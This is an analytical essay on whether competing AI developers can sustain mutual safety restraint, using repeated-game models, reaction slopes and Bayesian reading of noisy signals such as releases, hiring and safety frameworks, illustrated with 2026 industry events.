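# Mutual restraint between rival firms that see each other's safety effort only through noisy signals

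## Restraint, racing and what rival firms can see

Firms that develop a risky technology usually compete on speed, and spending time and money on safety slows a firm down. Each may still be willing to do it if its rivals do the same. Restraint here means sustaining more safety effort, or developing more slowly, than a firm would if it considered only its own immediate profit. Racing means developing at the pace that serves immediate profit, with little safety effort. A firm cannot inspect its rivals' accounts, so it sees only their products, prices, job advertisements and public statements, and has to guess at the rest. Economists who study competition have long asked whether restraint can last when firms rely on such guesses, and in 2026 artificial intelligence companies began to describe their own position in much the same terms.

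At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other large AI company would join. He replied "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said the companies could not simply slow down, mainly because of competition with China. SmarterX reported him as saying that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and that he was confident the two of them could work that out.

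In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for slower gains in capability now. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, then coordination among firms in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful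 CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their endorsements varied in content. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out, named no policy.

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic delayed pre-training (the long and expensive first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on that model's successors. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI called for common standards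 so that firms that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones, and said its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. At the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story.

### A game with two firms

In a simple game that models this situation, two firms each choose in every period whether to restrain or race. The table gives their profits for one period, with the firm's own profit first and its rival's second.

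| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that the firms meet only once. If the rival restrains, racing earns 3 instead of 2. If the rival races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither firm can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the only one here is for both to race. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm then earns 1 when each would have earned 2 if both had restrained.

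Repetition can change the result, because a firm that races today may pay for it tomorrow. How much tomorrow counts depends on the discount factor, written δ: the weight, between 0 and 1, that a firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Let both firms adopt a trigger strategy. Each restrains until it sees the other race, and from then on it races for ever. Let each also see exactly what the other did as soon as a period ends. A firm that keeps to restraint earns 2 in every period, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that breaks away earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is the better course if

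2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is the one-period gain from racing alone divided by the difference between the lone racer's profit and the profit under mutual racing. Here that is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. The threat is credible because once both firms expect permanent racing, neither gains by restraining alone.

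The discount factor reflects both interest and the chance that the contest will continue into the next period, provided that what comes after the contest does not depend on how the firms behaved during it. A firm that values next year's profit at 0.95 of this year's and sees a 60 per cent chance that the contest continues has a δ of 0.57, just enough to sustain restraint. If the chance drops to 50 per cent, δ is about 0.48, which is too low. If both firms know which period will be the last, the threat of punishment fails altogether. Nobody can punish racing in the final period, so both firms race then. Since they will race in the final period whatever happens, they have nothing to lose by racing in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the first.

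Patience makes restraint possible but not certain, because permanent racing remains an equilibrium at every δ. Take δ = 0.9 and let each firm choose once between the trigger strategy and racing throughout. Two firms that use the trigger strategy earn 20 each in total, and two that race earn 10 each. If only one firm races, it earns 12 and the other earns 9. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself. A firm does better with the trigger strategy if it thinks the probability that its rival has chosen it too is above 1/9. With δ = 0.6, that threshold rises to 2/3. Beliefs about the rival can therefore decide the outcome of the repeated game, although they did not matter in the single meeting.

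### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance or deadlock

Two other games are easy to confuse with this one. In an assurance game, each firm prefers to restrain if the other does, even if they meet only once. In deadlock, each firm prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. The figures below are one firm's profits in each case.

| | Both restrain | Firm races alone | Both race | Firm restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
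| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the assurance game, firms can sustain mutual restraint through confidence in each other, without the threat of punishment. With these numbers, a firm restrains if it thinks its rival is at least 2/3 likely to restrain. In a prisoner's dilemma, firms also need a threat and a way to see when to carry it out. Neither confidence nor a threat helps in deadlock, where a firm earns more when both race than when both restrain, so the prospect of its rival racing in reply gives it no reason to keep to mutual restraint.

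The public statements of 2026 are weaker evidence than they seem of which game the AI companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes its diagnosis because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while a company that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in the assurance game, where a company that restrains itself alone earns 0 as well. Hassabis's answer at Davos, if sincere, is evidence against deadlock. It does not show whether he would keep to a pause once his rivals had begun theirs, and only that would distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game.

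The statements also may not be sincere. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but startups can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* made a similar charge. Even a firm with no interest in safety might ask for such rules if they kept competitors out.

### What RAND assumes

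The most explicit treatment of the question comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries whose governments steer the firms within their borders. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Each country picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country’s chance is x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a penalty c, which stands for catastrophe or loss of control.

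A country that accelerates alone thus adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected prize and brings c on both countries. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds the gain, it is an assurance game, which RAND calls a coordination game. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, for example, the gain is 20. With c at 10, each country gets 60 from mutual restraint, 70 from racing alone, 50 from mutual racing and 30 from restraint alone. With c at 30, the same four outcomes are worth 60, 50, 30 and 10, so neither country gains by racing alone.

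So the analysis doesn't settle which of the two games the players are in, because that depends on how they weigh the danger against the prize. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". He was in effect putting A − B very high, which points to the prisoner's dilemma.

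The model's assumptions rule out Deadlock. Each country has an even chance of winning whether both restrain or both race, and c is positive, so mutual racing is always worse than mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call a negative c implausible because dangerous AGI would then have to benefit everyone. I think that reasoning dismisses the possibility too quickly when applied to firms.

A firm bears only part of the harm that a disaster would cause, and moving faster brings in revenue sooner, so the firm may well gain on balance from accelerating even where society loses a great deal. A firm that expects a race to widen its lead has another reason to prefer racing.

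RAND's model also assumes that one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole of c, so its rival adds no danger by accelerating too, and always does so. If a second racer added enough danger, holding back could be the better reply even to a rival that races. The players in the model are also identical. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that drops this symmetry and finds a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints.

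Unlike the simple game, RAND's repeated version ends when AGI arrives. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI has not yet arrived, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Permanent retaliation can sustain restraint if p is close to 1 and the interim returns are higher under mutual restraint than under mutual racing. As p approaches zero, the condition reduces to the simple game's comparison of c with (0.5 − x)(A − B). RAND holds p fixed. But if the companies are right that they may be close to automating AI research, p is falling, and the threat of later punishment weakens when the stakes are highest.

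All of this assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs and sees its past moves. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if a player can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating.

### Hidden effort, hidden type and who sees the signal

A firm may be uncertain about its rival's effort or its type. Hidden effort covers the rival's current actions, such as how many engineers it has put on safety this quarter or how long it tested a model. Hidden type is a lasting trait, such as how much the rival values safety at all. The difference affects how a firm should respond to bad news. Threatening to race can discipline a rival that would otherwise cut its effort. The threat has no effect on a rival that will race regardless, and the firm's main task is then to identify that type early. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, raised a doubt about type when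 he wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, pointing to OpenAI's efforts against proposals for mandatory third-party audits.

Firms learn whether a rival is racing or showing restraint through noisy signals, which depend on the rival's effort but also on chance or other causes. A late release, for example, may reflect extra testing or a failed training run. How much a firm should conclude from a signal depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the rival races than if it shows restraint. Because the signals are noisy, the trigger strategy that worked under perfect observation will eventually punish a firm that showed restraint.

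It also matters who receives a signal, because firms that plan to react together need to know that they are reacting to the same thing. All firms see a public signal, such as a product launch, a published essay or a signed accord, and all know that the others see it. A private signal reaches only one firm. Amodei gives an example in his November essay, perhaps unintentionally, when he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices made them choose Anthropic. A company that hears this learns something about Anthropic's conduct, and no third company knows that it has. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was describing a public signal when he said that he signed the employees' statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate.

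Safety effort is the money, staff and computing power a firm uses, or the delay it accepts, to lower the risk its technology creates. Rivals find it much harder to observe than output. A firm has to show customers its output to sell it, so a competitor can buy the product, test it and read the price. The firm does not have to show anyone its safety spending. The same engineers and chips can serve safety or capability, and good safety work largely results in accidents not happening, but careless firms also avoid accidents most of the time. The New Indian Express draws a contrast with arms control. A satellite can count missiles, but a data centre in which an AI trains its successor looks from outside like any other.

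Delay is the most visible part of safety effort, but even delay is hard for rivals to interpret. Anthropic publicly announced its six-week postponement, but Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). He also said that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to teams for safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. A rival can see when training resumes, but it cannot independently measure the continuing research or check what the transferred engineers are working on.

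Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that the companies agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. They would not push models past a set score until safety monitoring had caught up. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) noted that the companies would have to trust each other's numbers, and that new reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Even an honestly reported score would therefore leave a rival unsure how fast the firm was advancing.

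## How one firm's safety effort responds to another's

Suppose for the moment that a firm knows exactly how much safety effort its rival makes. In the simple games above, a firm could only restrain or race, but real effort comes in degrees. A firm that sees its rival move ten engineers to safety might move twelve of its own, or three, or take the chance to move some off it. The reaction slope is how much one firm changes its effort for each unit of change in the other's.

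### The slope from a profit function

Write e for the firm's own effort, r for its rival's and π for the firm's immediate profit, which depends on both. At the best level of e, a little more effort neither adds to profit nor takes from it, so the marginal profit ∂π/∂e is zero. If the rival then changes its effort by a small amount dr, marginal profit moves away from zero, and the firm has to change its own effort by some de to bring it back:

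(∂²π/∂e²) de + (∂²π/∂e∂r) dr = 0.

Rearranging gives the reaction slope:

de/dr = −(∂²π/∂e∂r) / (∂²π/∂e²).

The denominator is negative at a maximum, since otherwise the firm would gain by changing its effort. The slope therefore has the same sign as the cross derivative in the numerator, which measures how the rival's effort changes the return on the firm's own next unit of effort.

Suppose a firm's profit is π = e + 0.8er − e²/2, where e is its own safety effort and r is its rival's. The first term is the direct benefit of effort and the last is its rising cost. The middle term makes the firm's effort more profitable when its rival also makes some. Marginal profit is 1 + 0.8r − e, so the best response is e = 1 + 0.8r, which has a slope of 0.8. If both firms have this profit function, each settles at an effort of 5 and earns 12.5.

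When both firms make an effort of 5, neither is showing restraint, because 5 maximizes each firm's immediate profit given the other's effort. Each would earn 16.8 if both made an effort of 6. But a firm whose rival is at 6 would earn slightly more, 16.82, by making an effort of 5.8, so staying at 6 would be restraint.

A term that depends only on the rival's safety spending, r, such as the benefit of a world with fewer accidents, would change the firm's profit but not how that profit varies with the firm's own spending. A firm can therefore care a great deal about its rival's spending without changing its own in response.

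### When a careful rival makes a firm more careful

Economists call two firms' choices strategic complements if the cross derivative is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative. The terms come from the study of oligopoly, where a firm usually wants to raise its price when a competitor raises its own, and to produce less when a competitor produces more.

Safety efforts can be complements because firms compete for customers. A firm that delays a product for testing loses customers to any rival that has already released one. If the rival is testing too, the firm loses fewer customers for each week of delay.

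They can also be complements because of the way dangers combine. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises the chance of winning a race, and safety. In their main case any developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins, and the chances of avoiding one multiply. Let S be the probability that the firm itself causes no disaster, T the same for its rival, q the firm's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and d the cost of a disaster to each. Before the cost of computing power, the firm expects

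ST(q + d) − d.

A firm gains less from preventing its own disaster when its rival is more likely to cause one. For example, if performance is held fixed, with q at 0.5 and d at 1, raising S by 0.1 is worth 0.075 when T is 0.5 and 0.135 when T is 0.9.

The result depends on whose system can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues also consider a case in which only the winner's can. The firm then expects qS(1 + d) + (1 − q)Td − d. Because S and T are now in separate terms, the rival's safety no longer affects the return on the firm's own, but it still affects how much the firm wants to win. With S at 0.9 and d at 1, the value of a small gain in the chance of winning, per unit of probability, falls from 1.3 to 0.9 as T rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because losing to a careful rival is less dangerous. This frees resources from performance, but it is unclear whether they go to safety, since a firm less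 likely to win also has less reason to make its own system safe.

### When it lets the firm do less

Efforts are substitutes when firms contribute to the same shared protection and each addition helps less than the one before. Published safety research works roughly like this. If a rival finds and shares a way to stop models from leaking dangerous information, a firm can use the method without paying for it, and its own next project along the same lines adds less protection.

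*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a case in which firms cut their safety spending by exactly as much as another company raises its own, though that company is their supplier. The supplier provides a language model, and several competing firms build products on it. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. Each firm has a preferred total level of protection and pays only for what the provider has not supplied. If that level is 100, the firm adds 70 when the provider contributes 30, and 40 when the provider contributes 60. The slope of the firm's response is −1 until its own spending reaches zero. This free-riding does not lower total protection, but it cancels the gain that the provider's extra spending would otherwise have brought.

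Among competing firms, one firm's safety investment has almost no effect on another's. Tsoy simplifies the profit function by assuming that access to the model gives no firm a decisive advantage and that going without extra safety data costs little. Each firm's investment then does not depend on its rivals' investments. The unsimplified profit function implies that the investments are weak substitutes, meaning that a firm invests slightly less when its rivals invest more. A rival with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the firm, so the firm's own savings per sale apply to fewer sales. With two firms, a substitutability of 0.5 between their products, unit costs of 0.2 each and no customer willing to pay more than 1, halving the rival's cost reduces the return on the firm's own cost-cutting by about 4 per cent.

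In the same model, a firm that makes its product safer takes sales from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In the two-firm example, each firm gives reducing accident costs a third more weight than would maximise joint profit. If the firms agreed on safety spending in order to raise profits, they would therefore spend less.

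That conclusion covers harms such as toxic output and bad advice, which damage the seller's reputation or lead to a fine. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. For disasters that hit every firm regardless of which one causes them, the model by Jensen and colleagues, in which risks multiply, is the better guide, and it implies that firms' safety efforts are complements. Neither paper uses data from actual companies to estimate how one firm's effort responds to another's. In both, the sign of the response follows from the modellers' assumptions about how risks and sales combine.

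### Whether efforts return after a shock

An equilibrium is of limited use if a small disturbance drives firms away from it permanently. Suppose two firms take turns adjusting their safety effort. If the second firm changes its effort by one unit, the first changes its own by the slope of its response curve, and the second then responds to that change according to the slope of its own curve. Each round multiplies the disturbance by the product of the two slopes, so the equilibrium is stable if that product is below 1 in absolute value.

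Suppose the first firm's best response is −1 + 1.2r. If the second firm's is 1.5 + 0.7r, the product of the two slopes is 0.84. If the second firm's is instead 0.5 + 0.9r, the product is 1.08. In both cases, each firm's equilibrium effort is 5. The table shows how the second firm's effort changes after a shock lowers it to 4.

| Second firm's slope | At the shock | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
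|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.83 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 3.92 | 3.83 | 2.84 |

With the steeper slope, the decline continues until the first firm makes no effort and the second makes 0.5. Had the shock been upward, the same responses would have raised both efforts until the firms ran out of money. Stability depends on how both firms respond. The first firm overreacts in both rows, but a rival that responds less strongly is enough to keep their efforts stable.

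Theorists can miss this condition. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, analysed two firms whose research lowers their own costs and, through leaks, each other's. If a share β of every saving leaks, the reaction slope for research is

2(2 − β)(2β − 1) / (9bγ − 2(2 − β)²),

where b is the steepness of demand and γ shows how quickly research becomes more expensive. Research efforts are substitutes if less than half of the savings leak and complements if more than half do. Henriques (1990), in a comment on the paper, pointed out that the equilibrium can be unstable when little leaks. With bγ equal to 1 and no leaks, for instance, the slope is −4 and the product is 16. The slopes come back within bounds only when β is above roughly 0.18. Below that, comparing competing firms with cooperating ones means little, because the competing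 firms would never arrive at the equilibrium in the comparison.

### More than two firms

When n identical firms all adjust at once to the sum of their rivals' efforts, a disturbance common to all of them is multiplied each period by (n − 1) times the slope of each firm's response. The disturbance dies out only if that multiplier is below 1 in absolute value. Theocharis (1960), in *On the Stability of the Cournot Solution on the Oligopoly Problem*, found this for firms that choose how much to produce. With linear demand and constant unit costs, the slope is −1/2, so two firms converge, three oscillate by a constant amount forever, and four or more oscillate ever more widely.

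Four AI developers with a slope of 0.3 would therefore be stable, with a multiplier of 0.9, but with a slope of 0.4 the multiplier would be 1.2 and they would be unstable. If each firm responds to the average of its rivals' efforts rather than their sum, the multiplier equals the slope on that average, however many firms there are.

Slower adjustment can remove the instability caused by overshooting, but it only slows the drift away from equilibrium when efforts are strong complements. Suppose each firm moves only a tenth of the way to its best response in each period. With four of Theocharis's firms, the common disturbance is then multiplied by 0.75 each period instead of −1.5, so it dies out. With four developers whose efforts are complements with a slope of 0.4, it is multiplied by 1.02 instead of 1.2, so it still grows, but more slowly.

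The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson reached a similar condition in his study of arms races, published after his death as *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). In his equations a country's armaments x change at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g,

where y is the other country's armaments, k the strength of the reaction to them, a the drag of expense and g a standing grievance. A second equation of the same form governs y. Each country's slope is its reaction divided by its drag, k/a for the first, and the race levels off if the product of the two slopes is below 1. There is no absolute value in this condition because countries that adjust continuously do not leap past their targets. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, so his slopes stand for habits and not for best responses. He feared a spiral upward. With safety effort the dangerous spiral runs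 downward.

### Misreading the rival

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. A firm in that position responds to the effort it thinks its rival is making.

The two firms described earlier, with the best response 1 + 0.8r, settle at 5 when they see each other's effort clearly. If each reads the other's effort as 0.5 lower than it is, each chooses 1 + 0.8(r − 0.5). Both drop to 4.6 in the first round and 4.28 in the second, and they keep falling until they settle at 3. The error of 0.5 therefore lowers each firm's effort by 2 units, although neither wanted to do less than before and neither had changed its view of the risk.

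In general, the loss in effort equals the slope times the error, divided by 1 minus the slope. The same misreading lowers effort by 0.5 when the slope is 0.5 and by 4.5 when it is 0.9. Much of the loss occurs even if only one firm misreads the other. If only the first firm underestimates its rival's effort, its own effort settles at 3.89, and the rival, which reads the first firm accurately, drops to 4.11 in response.

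If efforts are substitutes, a firm that underestimates its rival's effort raises its own. For example, two firms that each respond to a rival's effort r with effort 9 − 0.8r settle at 5. If each underestimates the other's effort by 0.5, both settle at 5.22, because each is making up for a shortfall that does not exist.

When safety effort leaves little trace in the product, a rival is more likely to underestimate it than to overestimate it. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that bought access to those models could not have worked this out from using them.

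### Discounting a noisy signal

A sensible firm combines each signal with what it already expected of its rival. Suppose it expects the rival's safety effort to be 5 and receives a signal of 6. Assume that the rival's effort varies around the expected level with variance V, that the noise in the signal has variance N, and that both are normally distributed. The firm's best estimate then moves a fraction V/(V + N) of the way from 5 to 6. If the two variances are equal, the estimate is 5.5.

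Discounting a noisy signal flattens the reaction slope and makes the pair of firms more stable. A firm that would raise its effort by 0.8 for each unit it was sure its rival had added raises it by only 0.4 on average if it gives the signal a weight of 0.5. If each firm gives the signal a weight of 0.8, the unstable slopes of 1.2 and 0.9 fall to 0.96 and 0.72, and their product falls to 0.69.

Noise also reduces what a firm gains from restraint. At the equilibrium effort of 5, each firm earns 12.5. If one firm raises its effort to 6 and its rival stays at 5, the first firm's profit falls to 12. If the rival sees the change clearly, it moves to 5.8 and the first firm earns 15.84. If the rival discounts the signal by half, it moves only to 5.4 on average and the first firm earns 13.92, so noise removes more than half of the gain over the equilibrium profit. A rival convinced that it already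 knows the firm's choice gives the signal no weight and does not move.

Discounting noisy signals protects a firm only against chance errors. A firm that habitually expects too little safety effort from its rivals will keep underestimating their effort, and the more weight it gives to its expectations, the longer it will take to notice the mistake.

### Best responses and rules of reciprocity

A firm on its best-response curve matches its rival because matching is more profitable now. A firm can also follow a rule of reciprocity, giving up some profit now to influence what its rival does later. Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators could have had either motive, and an observer who saw only the two commitments could not tell which.

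The difference matters because a firm cannot gain by departing from a best response, but it may gain by departing from a rule. Suppose two firms have reached an effort of 6 each, and each follows the rule "do what the other did last period". If one slips to 5.8, it gains 0.02 in that period. In the next period it returns to 6 while its rival copies the slip, so it earns 15.84 instead of 16.8. The threat of this 0.96 loss deters any firm with a discount factor above about 0.02.

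Suppose one firm slips anyway. Under the rule, the other firm should copy the slip, but the firm that slipped is about to return to 6 in any case, because it follows the same rule. If the other firm ignores the slip, both stay at 6 from then on. If it copies the slip, it gains 0.02 today and loses 0.96 tomorrow, when its rival copies it in turn. So a firm patient enough to be deterred by the threat of copying would do better not to carry it out.

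Stanford (1986) proved a general version of this in *Subgame Perfect Reaction Function Equilibria in Discounted Duopoly Supergames Are Trivial*. If my rival's next move depends only on my last move, then my best plan depends on my own last move and not on my rival's. So I would not want to follow a rule for responding to my rival's last move, unless the response is the same every time. Under the only credible rules of this form, both firms repeat the equilibrium of the single meeting.

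Friedman and Samuelson (1994), in *Continuous Reaction Functions in Duopolies*, replied by letting each firm's rule depend on its own last move as well as its rival's. A firm can then treat a rival's cut in effort differently if it was made to punish a slip, and need not retaliate against it. Patient firms can sustain cooperation with such rules without drastic threats, because a small departure brings a small punishment.

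This remedy assumes that each firm knows what both of them did last. When effort is hidden, each firm knows only its own last move, so the two may disagree about whether a cut in effort was a punishment or a new offence. One way to handle such disagreements is for firms to follow rules that let some bad signals go unpunished.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Two AI companies have written responses to competitors into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models capable of severe harm and sets two danger levels, High and Critical. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it could lower the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area. It may do so only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly announces the change, stays more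 protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when the version came out.

OpenAI explains that a rival's careless release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. This is the same argument that makes the firms' safety efforts complements in the model where risks multiply. However, the clause allows OpenAI to do less when a rival does less but does not require it to do more when a rival does more, so over most of the range of the rival's effort, OpenAI's own effort stays the same.

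If two companies were both bound by this requirement to stay above the rival and saw each other accurately, they could not drag each other down, because the one with weaker safeguards would not be allowed to weaken them further. Misreading removes that protection. Suppose both start with safeguards at level 5, each under-reads the other by 0.5 and treats that gap as a lack of comparable safeguards, and each stays 0.1 above the level it sees. The first cuts to 4.6, the second reads this as 4.1 and cuts to 4.2, and every further step takes off another 0.4. The protection therefore depends mostly on the demand for rigorous confirmation, and the framework does not specify how OpenAI would confirm what another company has done inside its own systems.

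Rivals' safety efforts can also affect OpenAI's safeguards through a second route, which has fewer conditions. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those models are protected. Under OpenAI's framework, the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival do not apply to that judgement.

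OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied it to the company's newest model and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. The pauses that year do not look like responses to competitors. OpenAI said it halted some training for two weeks in the summer because of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own systems, and because of evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave the company's own safety standards as the reason for holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reaction slopes estimated from the events of 2026 could mislead, because if several developers become more careful after the same alarming incident, their efforts rise together even if none of them is responding to the others.

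Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Two rivals cannot both have a significant lead, so if both adopted only this condition, they would never pause together. A leader's pause would also shrink its lead if its rival kept working. A company that was six months ahead and regarded three months as the smallest significant lead could pause for three months before it no longer met the condition.

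## What releases, hiring and prices reveal about safety effort

A company that bases its safeguards or pauses on its rivals' behavior has to estimate how careful those rivals are and how far they have progressed. Most of its evidence is public: when a rival releases a model, whom it hires and loses, what it charges, what it publishes and how outsiders rate it. These signals vary with safety effort, but also for other reasons. How much a signal should change the company's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the rival is racing divided by its probability if the rival is exercising restraint.

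### Updating a belief about a rival

Suppose a firm believes there is a 0.7 probability that its rival is showing restraint, and the rival then releases a model unusually fast. A restrained rival would do this with probability 0.4 and a racing one with probability 0.6, so a fast release is 1.5 times as likely from a racing rival. Out of 100 such rivals, 70 would show restraint and 28 of those would release fast, while 30 would race and 18 of those would release fast. Restrained firms account for 28 of the 46 fast releases, so the firm should lower its estimate to 28/46, or about 0.61.

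Further signals are easier to combine using odds. The odds that the rival is racing start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and each independent signal multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. The fast release raises them to 0.64. Suppose the firm then learns that the rival has cut its safety hiring. A restrained rival would do this with probability 0.3 and a racing rival with probability 0.45, so the ratio is again 1.5. The odds rise to 0.96, and the firm's belief that the rival is restrained drops to 0.51.

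Multiplying once for each signal is a mistake if both signals have the same cause. Suppose a shortage of cash causes every fast release. In three quarters of those cases, the shortage also cuts safety hiring, whether or not the rival is racing, and hiring never drops otherwise. A drop in hiring still has a probability of 0.3 under restraint (three quarters of 0.4) and 0.45 under racing, so it looks as informative as before. But a firm that already knows about the fast release learns nothing more from the drop in hiring, so its belief should stay at 0.61.

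Even one weak signal can change what a firm does. In the assurance game described earlier, a firm restrains only if it thinks its rival is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. A single fast release lowers its belief below that threshold, even though a restrained rival would release fast 40 per cent of the time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold was 1/9, and the firm would give up restraint only after eight independent signals of this strength.

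These probabilities are only illustrative. Estimating real ones would take a long record of releases by firms whose conduct later became known, and the AI industry is too young to have one.

### Releases and system cards

A fast release may mean that a company skipped tests, or that a training run went well, new chips arrived or a competitor was about to launch. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The card helps readers distinguish between these explanations, but the developer decides what goes into it.

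Experts who see only a company's published evidence can disagree with its conclusion. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key areas. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists material that Anthropic supplied privately, such as an internal review of the report and some internal monitoring results. A rival that saw only the original report could easily have thought Anthropic more careless than it was.

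Releases also lag behind the models that companies use internally. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of these finished training between July and October.

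The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, about ten weeks of progress a year at the old rate, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend, because they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that, as thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A rival developer is somewhat better placed than these outsiders to judge the pace of progress, because it knows how much its own unreleased models are speeding up its research.

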